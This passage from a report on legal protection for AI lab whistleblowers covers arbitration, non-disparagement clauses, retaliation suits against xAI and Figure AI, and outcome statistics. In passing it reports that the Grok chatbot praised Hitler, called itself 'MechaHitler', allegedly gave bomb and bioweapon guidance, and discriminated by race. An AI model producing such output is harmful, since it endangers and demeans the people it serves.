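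Other laws protect different kinds of reports. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, voids terms in separation agreements that forbid people to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making the reports it protects, including some about dangers that break no law. NZ Herald mentions a 2023 National Labor Relations Board ruling that severance agreements with broad restrictions on what employees can say are generally illegal. But federal labour law excludes supervisors, and a later board can reverse the ruling.

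A lab therefore has little power to stop an employee from taking report A to the SEC or report B to a state agency. It has much more power over someone who publicly criticises lawful conduct, which is what Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep people quiet.

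Employees may also overestimate what they have signed away. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey respondent who believed that going to the government would have breached confidentiality agreements with the company. That belief would usually be wrong if the employee was reporting lawbreaking. One response can't show how common the mistake is, but an unenforceable agreement can still keep employees silent if they think it is enforceable.

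### What labs promise their staff

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In it, the company offers an anonymous hotline and promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith. Wilson and colleagues were still unsure in 2025 how far the company's assurances went. OpenAI had said that it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, which is weaker than promising not to punish them, and its statement did not appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

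Anthropic made a more specific promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. It said that any non-disparagement clause it used would let people raise safety concerns publicly and reveal that the clause existed. OpenAI's old agreements forbade both.

SB 53 has since required large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The rest depends mainly on the company. An employer can usually rewrite its policies, and American courts often don't treat them as contracts. A promise would be more binding if the lab put it in its SB 53 safety framework.

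### Where arbitration clauses apply

A pre-dispute arbitration clause is a term in an employment contract that sends future disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The employee files a demand with an organisation such as the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the two sides usually choose an arbitrator from a list. They exchange fewer documents than in court, then argue the case at a private hearing without a jury. A judge can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and not for an ordinary mistake about the law.

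Arbitration's limits on document requests can weaken an employee's retaliation case, since most of the evidence of a manager's motive is in the employer's files. An employee may still prefer arbitration because it is quicker and keeps her name out of public court records.

In *The Growing Use of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018), the labour relations scholar Alexander Colvin estimated from a survey of employers that arbitration clauses covered 56% of non-union private-sector employees.

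In 2010, Congress banned agreements that require employees to arbitrate future Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims. An employee of Google or Anthropic who reports a fraud on investors can therefore take her retaliation claim under that law to court, even if she signed an arbitration agreement when she joined. The ban does not cover Dodd-Frank claims or, in general, claims under state law. California passed a law in 2019 to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked it in 2023 because it conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act.

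An employee with both federal and state claims could therefore have to contest the same dismissal in court and in arbitration. If Sanford Wadler had signed an arbitration clause, a jury might have decided his Sarbanes-Oxley claim against Bio-Rad while an arbitrator decided his California claim.

Congress made another exception in 2022, for disputes over sexual assault and sexual harassment, but judges can read it narrowly. A former Meta manager sued the company for retaliation that followed complaints about its treatment of female employees. In September 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan sent the case to arbitration because the suit did not adequately allege sexual harassment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025). The judge also paused the court case, according to Mealey's *Meta’s Motion To Compel Arbitration Granted In Civil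 Rights Act ‘Retaliation’ Suit* (2025).

In August 2026 another federal judge thought arbitration was probably the better place for claims by laid-off Meta workers, who alleged that the company had used AI to pick out disabled staff (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). Under current federal law, an employee fired for reporting a dangerous model would be no better able to avoid an arbitration clause, although Sayidali and colleagues note that bills before Congress would ban such clauses for AI whistleblowers.

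### How employees fare in arbitration

The best-known study of outcomes is Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011). California requires arbitration providers to publish data on their cases, and Colvin used the American Arbitration Association's reports on 3,945 cases under employers' standard arbitration procedures. Arbitrators decided 1,213 of these cases after a hearing. He compared the results with court figures from earlier research, mainly a 2003 study by Theodore Eisenberg and Elizabeth Hill.

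| | Arbitration | Federal discrimination trials | State employment trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee win rate | 21.4% | 36.4% | 57% |
| Median award to winners | $36,500 | $176,426 | $85,560 |
| Average award to winners | $109,858 | $394,223 | $575,453 |
| Average time to a decision | 362 days | 709 days | 818 days |

Employees won less often in arbitration than in federal trials and received much less when they won, though arbitration took about half as long. Counting losses as zero, employees received an average of about $23,500 in arbitration and $143,500 in federal trials.

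Differences between the cases could explain some of the gap between win rates in arbitration and at trial. Judges dismiss many weak claims before trial, while arbitrators hear more of them. David Sherwyn, Samuel Estreicher and Michael Heise made this strong objection in 2005. The 21.4% employee win rate Colvin found in arbitration is lower than the rate at trial but higher than the 13% for federal employment cases when pretrial dismissals are included, so it does not prove that a given employee is less likely to win in arbitration.

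Pay may explain some of the gap in awards. More than four fifths of the employees in Colvin's data earned less than $100,000 a year, and back pay depends on salary. Eisenberg and Hill had found that higher-paid employees did about as well in arbitration as in court on claims that did not involve discrimination. That is encouraging for AI researchers, but many of those employees had probably negotiated their own contracts. A researcher who signs a lab's standard form on her first day has less say over the procedure.

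Colvin's other main finding is that employees won less often, and won less money, against employers that had been through several arbitrations. They did even worse when the arbitrator had handled an earlier case involving that employer. Arbitrators may favour companies that could hire them again, but large employers may also have better lawyers or settle their weakest cases. The data cannot fully separate these explanations.

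Arbitration clauses may matter most for people who never file a claim. In *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018), the law professor Cynthia Estlund compared the few thousand employment arbitrations filed each year with the number she would expect if covered employees brought claims as often as other employees sued. The filings fell short by several hundred thousand a year. Her estimate relies on rough assumptions, and some employees may have settled informally, but the gap is so large that many people with arbitration clauses must be dropping claims they would otherwise have taken to court. One likely reason is that lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have little interest in cases with small awards.

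All these figures cover employment disputes of many kinds, so none is a win rate for whistleblowers.

### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

A company can also use an arbitration clause to bring its own claim. Meta has done this against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who was director of global public policy when the company was called Facebook. It fired her in August 2017. She gives her account in *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), her lawsuit against Meta, and the company disputes much of it. Meta told KQED that it had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that her book made false accusations about its executives.

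Two weeks after her dismissal, she signed a severance agreement that forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff or its products, and required disputes to go to arbitration. Meta says she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she signed under duress, because she needed the health insurance and the company owed her more than $300,000 in business expenses. The dismissal had also cost her 13,167 unvested shares, which she valued at about $8 million in 2026.

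Wynn-Williams sent the SEC a 78-page report in April 2024. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, in which she accused Facebook's leaders of sexual harassment and of offering the Chinese government access to users' data. On March 7, four days before publication, Meta asked the American Arbitration Association (AAA) for an emergency order. The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on March 11. Wynn-Williams did not attend, and she says Meta sent the notice to an email address she no longer used.

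Gowen issued the order the next day. He found that Meta would probably win its contract claim and would suffer immediate and irreparable loss without the order. He told Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book, to stop making critical comments whether or not she believed they were true, and to retract earlier ones where she could. Insurance Journal reported that he did not order the publisher to do anything, since it had never signed the agreement. The book became a bestseller while Wynn-Williams was barred from promoting it.

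The process took five days and did not settle whether anything in the book was false. Truth is a defence to a libel claim, but a non-disparagement clause also covers true statements. A court asked to stop someone from speaking before a trial would also have to consider the First Amendment. Wynn-Williams argues that Meta chose arbitration to get an order no court would have granted.

Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the agreement, so 16 breaches would cost her more than the whole payout. It also wants other damages and some of her income from the book. In March 2026 it asked a second arbitrator, who is handling the full case, for a further $1,500 for each breach of the emergency order, plus its legal fees.

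The breaches Meta alleged included appearances at public events where, according to Wynn-Williams, she discussed subjects such as AI and digital warfare without mentioning Meta or the book. In April 2026, the second arbitrator told her that she would probably break the order by appearing anywhere she should expect her presence to encourage sales. The following month she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales, and Meta asked for sanctions over that appearance too.

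Her case shows more about the risks of publishing a book than about the risks of making a confidential report. Meta based its claim on the memoir, and the SEC's rule would have made it hard to base one on her report to the agency. But the order made her wary even of talking to politicians. When Gowen refused to withdraw the order on March 31, 2025, he suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators, because they might repeat what she told them. She still testified at a Senate hearing nine days later. Meta declined to comment on whether it would seek sanctions over her testimony.

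She sued Meta in federal court in California on June 25, 2026, asking a judge to throw out the order and declare the severance agreement invalid (Ortutay, 2026). One argument relies on the Silenced No More Act, which took effect more than four years after she signed, so Meta can argue that it came too late to help her. Another relies on the 2022 exception for sexual harassment disputes. Her case for it looks stronger than the Manhattan manager's because she alleges explicit sexual remarks and unwanted physical contact, but the claim in arbitration is Meta's and concerns a contract.

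The judge heard arguments over the emergency order in August, and the arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the order was still in force in early December 2026, nearly 21 months after Gowen issued it.

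## Retaliation claims by employees of AI companies

Two engineers have brought suits that concern the safety of AI products, whereas Meta's case against Wynn-Williams is about a memoir. Devin Kim worked on the chatbot Grok at xAI, and Robert Gruendel tested humanoid robots at Figure AI. Both lost their jobs in September 2025 after warning managers that the product could hurt people. Four months later, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive, and she and the company disagree about why. No court appears to have decided whether any of the three dismissals was retaliation, and nearly all the public information about them comes from one side or the other.

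### Devin Kim's warnings at xAI

Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, give his account in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which they filed in a California state court on June 9. Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built the software that its staff used to collect training data. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and told him that "AI will kill us all anyway".

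| Date | Warning, according to Kim | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI was putting too few resources into safety | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger tests for biological risks and training to refuse dangerous questions | The head of a research team |
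| August 2025 | Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups | The legal department, Ba and others |
| September 12, 2025 | An update on the safety project | Elon Musk |

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved to the safety team full time. He planned to present his findings on bias to the company's leaders the week of September 15.

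On Monday of that week, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out", and fired him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there were no grounds for the dismissal. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no reply.

xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The press does not appear to have reported any formal answer, arbitration motion or ruling by early December 2026, though the court's file may contain some.

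### How the complaint turns a danger into a breach of law

Kim's warnings about bombs and biological weapons mostly described dangers that no law forbids. Section 1102.5 does not protect such reports, and SB 53, which protects some of them, took effect more than three months after xAI fired him. His lawyers therefore had to present the dangers as breaches of law. They argue that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", and name several laws that xAI might break.

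One is a federal criminal law that forbids giving someone instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use them for a violent federal crime. The complaint alleges that Grok would give such instructions to users whose intentions xAI "knew or had reason to know". This standard is looser than the statute's, which requires actual knowledge. When a chatbot answers a stranger's question about anthrax, the company usually doesn't know what the stranger plans to do.

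Kim's lawyers also cite a section of California's Government Code, which declares that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI and that the technology needs guardrails against bioterrorism, among other risks. The section covers almost everything Kim complained about, but the passage they quote reads as a statement of policy, and it's hard to see how xAI could have broken it. It may be more useful for his separate claim that the firing violated public policy, since he has to show that the state has such a policy.

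The consumer protection laws look more promising. Kim says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased when his work showed that it wasn't. This theory doesn't depend on a terrorist being involved or on guessing what a user intends, but it does require a false statement to customers. The complaint neither quotes one nor describes Kim telling his managers that the company's marketing was untrue. Section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation, so he may not have needed to name the law at the time. He would still have to persuade a jury that in 2025 he was thinking about lawbreaking and not only about safety.

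xAI could also argue that most of these violations had not happened yet. An employee who reports that a model will probably help somebody commit a crime is making a prediction, and a judge might decide that section 1102.5 covers only violations that have occurred or are under way. The findings on racial bias are less exposed to this objection because they described how Grok already behaved.

The bias findings are also Kim's most recent and best-documented disclosure. He sent them to the legal department in writing, Ba got a copy, and xAI fired him within weeks. If he wins, it may well be because of the bias disclosure, which would leave open whether California law protects an engineer who warns only about biological weapons.

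Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a new coding model to avoid safety tests required by EU rules, until Musk intervened. This is the clearest alleged breach of law in the complaint, but Kim does not claim to have reported it. Even if he had, section 1102.5, unlike British law, might not have covered a breach of foreign law.

An xAI engineer who gave the same warnings today would be at least partly better protected. Someone on the safety team who told a supervisor that Grok gave expert help with a biological weapon could rely on SB 53 without identifying another law the company had broken. But in January 2025, when Kim first warned about weapons, he was running research tools, and SB 53 would probably not have covered him in that job. Its danger provision would not have covered his findings on bias either.

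### Kim's evidence of motive

Kim has several kinds of evidence that investigators look for. The firing came three days after his update to Musk. Ba had allegedly been openly hostile to safety work. By Kim's account, Hendrycks said that Ba also kept changing his reason for the dismissal when the two argued about it that night.

The timing may also help Kim's second claim, under section 98.6, which has a 90-day presumption of retaliation. It helps him under section 1102.5 too, because that section forbids an employer to fire someone because it believes they may report a violation. The presentation therefore matters even though Kim never gave it.

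xAI has not given its side in public. It might argue that Ba was unhappy with how the project was going, or that the company had tolerated Kim's complaints for nine months and even moved him to the safety team. The complaint itself portrays Musk as wanting proper safety tests and Ba as defying him. That could suggest that the company's most powerful person welcomed Kim's reports, but the motive that counts is that of the person who made the decision, and Kim alleges that this was Ba.

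Hendrycks is likely to be an important witness, but xAI could question his impartiality because he is executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that hired Kim. The group appointed Kim to the new post of president a week before Kim sued. Its announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), described him as joining from xAI and did not mention the dismissal.

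Kim was back in a senior job less than nine months after losing the old one. His case is a poor guide to what others can expect, because a colleague who had opposed his firing led the organisation that hired him. He also moved from a company that builds leading models to a nonprofit that studies their risks, which fits the earlier evidence that whistleblowers often find good work but not in the same field.

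Kim's new job would limit the back pay he could recover, but not necessarily the value of his lost shares. He claims that xAI fired him partly to prevent his equity from vesting, and he is suing for breach of an implied promise of good faith as well as for retaliation, wrongful discharge and unfair competition. He asks for lost pay and benefits, damages for distress, punitive damages and legal fees, but does not name a sum or specifically ask for reinstatement.

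### Whether Kim will get a jury

Kim has asked for a jury trial. Whether he signed an arbitration clause is not public, but another case suggests that SpaceX would try to enforce one. Eight SpaceX engineers sued after the company fired them for raising concerns about sexual harassment and discrimination, and SpaceX asked the courts to send the case to arbitration. An appeals court refused on November 10, 2026 (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*).

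The SpaceX engineers' case was not about AI, and they avoided arbitration under the exception for sexual harassment disputes. The Ninth Circuit held that they did not have to "adequately allege" harassment to stay in court, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. That reading is more generous to employees than the one that sent the Meta manager in Manhattan to arbitration. But Kim does not allege harassment, so if he signed an arbitration clause, he would need another way to avoid it.

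Nor can he use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on such clauses, because xAI was still privately held when it fired him.

### Robert Gruendel and the robots at Figure AI

Figure AI, which investors valued at $39 billion in 2025, makes humanoid robots controlled by its own AI models. It is not an AI lab, but its dispute with Gruendel is about what happens when a company puts an unpredictable AI system into a powerful machine.

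Gruendel formally started as the company's principal robot safety engineer on October 7, 2024. He alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risk, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. The company's leaders at first approved his safety plan but, he says, became less interested as they pushed to get the robots into people's homes.

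In July 2025 he measured how hard the robot could hit. By his calculations, it struck with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He told the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and says he got no answer. He then told the chief engineer that staff needed to be kept away from the robots. He alleges that a malfunctioning robot once punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

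Figure dismissed him on September 2, 2025, and he sued on November 21 in the federal court for Northern California (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)). According to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), he is seeking lost wages and benefits, compensation for the damage to his career, and statutory and punitive damages. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a ruling.

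Gruendel's complaints combine all three kinds of report. His warnings about the hazard to staff are closest to report B, because employers have a legal duty to protect their workers from serious danger. He could point to measurements and a dented refrigerator, whereas Kim had to argue about what Grok might help a stranger do. Gruendel's warnings about risks to future customers are closer to report C, because the robots were not yet in ordinary homes.

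He also alleges that Figure showed investors a thorough safety plan and then weakened it after they invested. He says he warned the company's leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent", so his warning is a version of report A. But Figure was a private company, so Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply, and Dodd-Frank would protect him only if he had gone to the SEC before Figure fired him. Neither Gizmodo nor the blog post mentions a report to the SEC. The federal workplace-safety law would also have been a poor choice, because its 30-day deadline for complaining to OSHA passed on October 2.

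Figure may have given two different reasons for dismissing Gruendel. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had "terminated [him] for poor performance" and that it would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that when the company fired him, it cited a "change in business direction". If he can prove that, the switch would be good evidence that at least one of the explanations was an excuse. He also says that the vice president who fired him had praised his "continued growth and impact" and given him a $10,000 raise about five weeks earlier.

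The raise could help either side. It makes a claim of poor performance harder to believe, but it came after more than nine months of safety complaints, so Figure can argue that it was rewarding an outspoken employee rather than planning to punish him. Gruendel would answer that his most serious warnings came later. Figure may also cite his June 2025 LinkedIn post praising its "safety-forward approach", but that post was about the robot's battery, and many people praise their employer in public while arguing with it in private.

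### The dismissal at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the "adult mode" that Sam Altman announced for ChatGPT in October 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after she took a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation Beiermeister calls "absolutely false". The company denies that the dismissal had anything to do with concerns she had raised. The *Journal* relied on anonymous sources for part of the sequence of events, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

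She does not appear to have publicly brought a retaliation claim. If she did, her objection would be report C, because a chatbot that discusses sex with adults is generally legal. SB 53 would not help her, because the harm is far short of a catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety. Those might qualify under section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed that the product would expose children to material in violation of a particular law.

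Even if she had made a protected disclosure, she would have to show that it contributed to her dismissal, and the public facts fit several explanations. A colleague may have made a sincere complaint, and OpenAI would have dismissed any executive on the same findings. The complaint may have been sincere but minor, and she would have received only a warning if she hadn't fought the company over adult mode. Or managers may have already wanted her gone and used the complaint as an excuse. The dismissal would be lawful in the first case and could be retaliation in the other two.

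To tell them apart, a lawyer would want to know who first complained and when, whether any manager had encouraged the complaint, who ran the investigation, and what happened to other executives who faced similar accusations. Most of this information is in OpenAI's files. A plaintiff can demand those files only after filing a claim, but she may need some of them to decide whether to file.

California's contributing-factor test would help her with the second history, because OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. But employers use accusations of misconduct as evidence to meet that burden, and US federal agencies usually do meet it.

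Sayidali and colleagues present the dismissal as part of a pattern of AI companies silencing their staff, but concede that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation". This weakens the example, because the timing is the only public evidence connecting her objections to the dismissal, and the company could have dismissed her then for another reason. Their other point, that colleagues may draw their own conclusions and keep quiet, does not depend on which side is telling the truth.

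### How much weight three dismissals can bear

| | Kim | Gruendel | Beiermeister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of report | Mostly C, argued as B | A, B and C | Mostly C |
| Legal route | California law, in state court | Retaliation and wrongful termination, in federal court | No known claim |
| From dismissal to lawsuit | 267 days | 80 days | None known |
| Time since dismissal, at December 5, 2026 | Nearly 15 months | 15 months | 11 months |
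| Work since | President of the Center for AI Safety | Not reported | Not reported |

These cases can't show how often employees win, because nobody has yet won or lost. Even verdicts in both lawsuits would be too few for a reliable estimate. If employees won half of all such cases, there would still be a one-in-four chance that Kim and Gruendel would both lose. Other claims may be in private arbitration or settlement talks, and the people who sue in public may have unusually strong evidence or unusually little to lose. The number of lawsuits is an even weaker guide to how often AI companies retaliate, since nobody knows how many employees have raised similar concerns and kept their jobs.

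Kim and Gruendel both say they gave their warnings internally, so a statute that protected only reports to the government would not have protected either of them. Kim's complaint also shows how inventive a legal argument must be to bring a warning about biological weapons under a law that protects reports of violations.

If xAI asks the judge to dismiss the retaliation claim, the judge may have to decide, well before any trial, whether predicting that a model will help people break the law counts as reporting a violation. Another trial judge could disagree, and only an appellate ruling could settle the question for the whole state. Because SB 53 now protects some of the same disclosures, a defeat for Kim would matter most to engineers outside safety teams, who still depend on section 1102.5.

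Later cases may be harder for employees to win, because employers are getting legal advice on handling whistleblowers. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, warns companies that people dismissed after raising AI risks can sue under California and New York law. It recommends prompt, well-documented investigations and suggests that companies consider consulting a lawyer before even cutting off a whistleblower's access to company systems. By Kim's account, xAI fired him in an evening meeting, gave shifting reasons and took his laptop as he left. A company that followed the firm's advice would investigate his concerns, record its doubts about his work as they arose, and have a single explanation ready when it dismissed him. Following the advice would lead some companies to treat their staff better, but others would only leave less evidence of retaliation.

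## What the records imply for a lab employee who reports a danger

Neither Devin Kim nor Robert Gruendel has a verdict yet, so the best guide to a lab employee's prospects is what happened to people in other jobs. The table compares the whistleblowers' records with two broader ones, for employment arbitration and job-discrimination suits. A dash marks a figure missing from the published data.

| Record | Claims counted | Win rate when decided | Settled | Time taken | Usual remedy |
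|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley complaints at OSHA, fiscal 2018–2023 | 803 | 1.9% | 19% | Over 180 days for at least one in nine | Reinstatement, back pay |
| Nuclear workers' complaints at OSHA, fiscal 2018–2023 | 159 | 2.2% | 27% | – | Reinstatement, back pay |
| US federal employees' appeals, fiscal 2024–2025 | 1,179 | 3.9% | 24% | – | Reinstatement, back pay |
| California Labor Commissioner, 2019–2021 | 6,251 | 9.2% | 20% | Over two years for five of the nine winners in 2021 | About $40,000 |
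| State court opinions, early 2012 | 34 (five unfinished) | 10% | – | – | Damages |
| British tribunals, 2020–21 | 1,961 | 12% | At least 33% | Over two years for some hearing dates | Compensation |
| US employment arbitration, all disputes, 2003–2007 | 1,213 | 21% | – | 362 days on average | Median award $36,500 |
| US job-discrimination suits, 1988–2003 | 1,672 | 4.5% | 58% | About a year | Median trial award $153,000 |

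Whistleblowers rarely win outright in any of these places, and the most common good result is a settlement. OSHA recorded 17 Sarbanes-Oxley settlements for every merit finding.

The reasons for losing vary more. They include gaps in coverage in the early Sarbanes-Oxley cases and the employer's defence in federal employees' appeals. Settlements vary the most, from an average of about $7,600 at the California Labor Commissioner's Office to the $4.1 million Walter Tamosaitis received for his nuclear claim.

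### Discrimination suits as a base rate

Like whistleblowers, people who sue for discrimination usually have to prove a manager's motive from evidence the employer holds, so their suits are a useful comparison. *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization?* (Nielsen, Nelson and Lancaster, 2010) covers suits filed in federal court from 1988 to 2003, including those that never led to a published opinion. *Four Decades of Federal Civil Rights Litigation* (Eisenberg, 2015) reports how the 1,672 cases in that study ended.

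| Outcome | Suits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the suit early | 317 | 19% |
| Settled early | 833 | 50% |
| Employee lost on summary judgment | 293 | 18% |
| Settled late | 129 | 8% |
| Employee lost at trial | 68 | 4% |
| Employee won at trial | 32 | 2% |

Excluding settlements, employees won 32 of 710 cases, or 4.5%. They won about a third of the trials, but only one suit in 17 went to trial.

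*Employment Discrimination Plaintiffs in Federal Court* (Clermont and Schwab, 2009) used the courts' own database and found that discrimination plaintiffs won 15% of the cases that ended in a judgment from 1979 to 2006, compared with 51% for plaintiffs in other civil cases. Trials used to be more common, which probably explains part of the gap between 15% and 4.5%. About 18% of discrimination cases ended in a trial in 1979 and under 3% in 2006, and plaintiffs won 28% of trials but only 4% of cases that a judge decided on a motion beforehand.

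Discrimination plaintiffs won 38% of jury trials and 20% of trials before a judge alone. This gap gives a lab employee some reason to value a jury trial, but it does not prove that juries are more favorable to plaintiffs, because lawyers may send different kinds of cases to juries and judges.

These figures largely explain how whistleblowers fare in court. The 10% win rate in the state court opinions lies between the two estimates for discrimination suits, and California juries found for whistleblowers slightly more often than for discrimination plaintiffs. Most people who sue over an employer's motive and don't settle will lose, whether or not they blew the whistle.

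At the agency level, however, early Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers won less often than employees who complained of discrimination. OSHA found for the employee in 3.6% of early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that takes discrimination complaints, did so in about 9% of the disability complaints and 14% of the sexual harassment complaints it decided from fiscal 2003 to 2005. The difficulty of proving motive cannot explain that gap, since the EEOC's complainants faced the same difficulty.

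Settlement rates depend more on where people take a claim than on what it is about. About 15% of discrimination complaints settled at the EEOC and 12% of early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints settled at OSHA, while 58% of the discrimination suits in federal court settled. Lawsuits cost money to bring, so lawyers turn away weak cases, and employees who sue can demand the company's documents. A researcher with a lawyer and a claim she can take to court is therefore more likely to get a settlement than OSHA's tables suggest.

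### Whether weak claims explain the low win rates

By June 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2010), employers' lawyers argued that employees seldom won because their complaints were weak. The best claims may have settled, leaving weaker ones to be decided, which would support the lawyers' argument.

California's settled claims were probably stronger than its decided ones, though few can have looked like sure winners. The Labor Commissioner's average settlement was about 19% of the average order in an employee's favour. If the two sides settled for roughly what a claim was worth, they gave a typical settled claim about a 19% chance of success, twice the 9.2% win rate for decided claims. This estimate is rough because workers may accept less to be paid sooner, and the settled claims may have involved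 smaller sums.

The objection is weaker for federal employees who prove that a protected disclosure contributed to their punishment. Their claims are not frivolous, yet 91% of these employees lost in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Selection may explain some of those losses, but an employee can evidently prove most of a retaliation claim and still be very likely to lose.

Weak claims also don't easily explain why employees do worse than employers on appeal in discrimination suits. An employee who wins at trial has already survived a motion to dismiss, summary judgment and the pressure to settle. But Clermont and Schwab found that appeals courts reversed 41% of the employee trial victories they ruled on, compared with 9% of employers' victories. Most trial losers don't appeal, so the courts overturned only about one in ten employee victories overall. Clermont and Schwab tentatively attribute the gap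 to judges' attitudes, but concede that weak claims and too many hopeless appeals could also produce it.

The win rate also did not rise as people learned how the Sarbanes-Oxley Act worked. Modesitt puts it at 1.8% for OSHA investigations in the Act's first ten years, almost the same as the later figure in the table.

The objection is partly right, because a 2% win rate does not mean that a researcher with good evidence has a 2% chance of winning. But whether people with strong claims do well depends on what companies pay in settlements, and little is known about that beyond California's figures, which mostly cover low-paid workers.

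### What one researcher might recover

An example shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose a researcher at a publicly listed lab in California earns $300,000 a year and holds $1.2 million in shares that would vest evenly over the next three years. She tells her manager about a problem, and the lab fires her a month later. She is out of work for six months, then takes a job that pays $250,000 a year with no shares. Over three years she loses $275,000 in pay and $1.2 million in shares, a total of $1.475 million.

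The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- Her chance of receiving any money is between 20% and 60% if the law clearly covers her report. About a fifth of complainants got a settlement or a favourable ruling at OSHA and at the California Labor Commissioner's Office, and 60% of discrimination plaintiffs settled or won in federal court.
- The lab pays her between $150,000, which is half a year's salary, and $737,500, which is half of everything she lost. No data support either figure.
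- Her lawyer takes 40% of whatever she receives, leaving her between $90,000 and $442,500.
- She has not signed an arbitration clause. Tax and interest are left out.

| Report | Route | Chance of any payment | Likely delay | Average recovery after legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lab lied to investors | Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5 | 20–60% | Six months to two years | $18,000–$266,000 |
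| B: lab hid a critical safety incident | Section 1102.5, and SB 53 if she works on safety | 20–60% | Six months to two years | $18,000–$266,000 |
| C: model helps with a biological weapon, researcher works on safety | SB 53, with a public-policy claim for damages | 10–50% | One to four years | $9,000–$221,000 |
| C: same danger, researcher works on products | Public-policy claim alone | 0–15% | One to two years | $0–$14,000 |

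The last column is the chance of a payment multiplied by its size, so it is an average over many such researchers. At the bottom of the range for report A, one in five would keep $90,000 and the rest would get nothing. At the top, three in five would keep $442,500. Even the top figure is only 18% of the loss.

The chances for report C are guesses. SB 53 has no court record, and its whistleblower provisions do not mention damages, so a company's lawyers would have more to argue about and more reason to appeal. Because the product researcher's claim is weak, the estimate includes only the smaller payment, and she may not get even that.

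A researcher at a privately held lab who made report A to her manager would not have the Sarbanes-Oxley claim but would still have the one under section 1102.5, so her range would barely change. If she had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission before the lab dismissed her, she could also claim double back pay under Dodd-Frank. Doubling the $275,000 in lost pay would add about $50,000 to the top of her range, assuming she again settles for half of what she could claim.

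#### Which assumptions matter most

The shares matter most in the calculation. If the lab's lawyers persuade her that no judge would compensate her for unvested shares, half of her claim is worth $137,500 instead of $737,500, and the top estimate for report A falls from $266,000 to about $50,000. The chance of a payment matters less, since raising it from 20% to 60% only triples the average. If her lawyer took a third of the settlement instead of 40%, the top estimate would rise by just $30,000.

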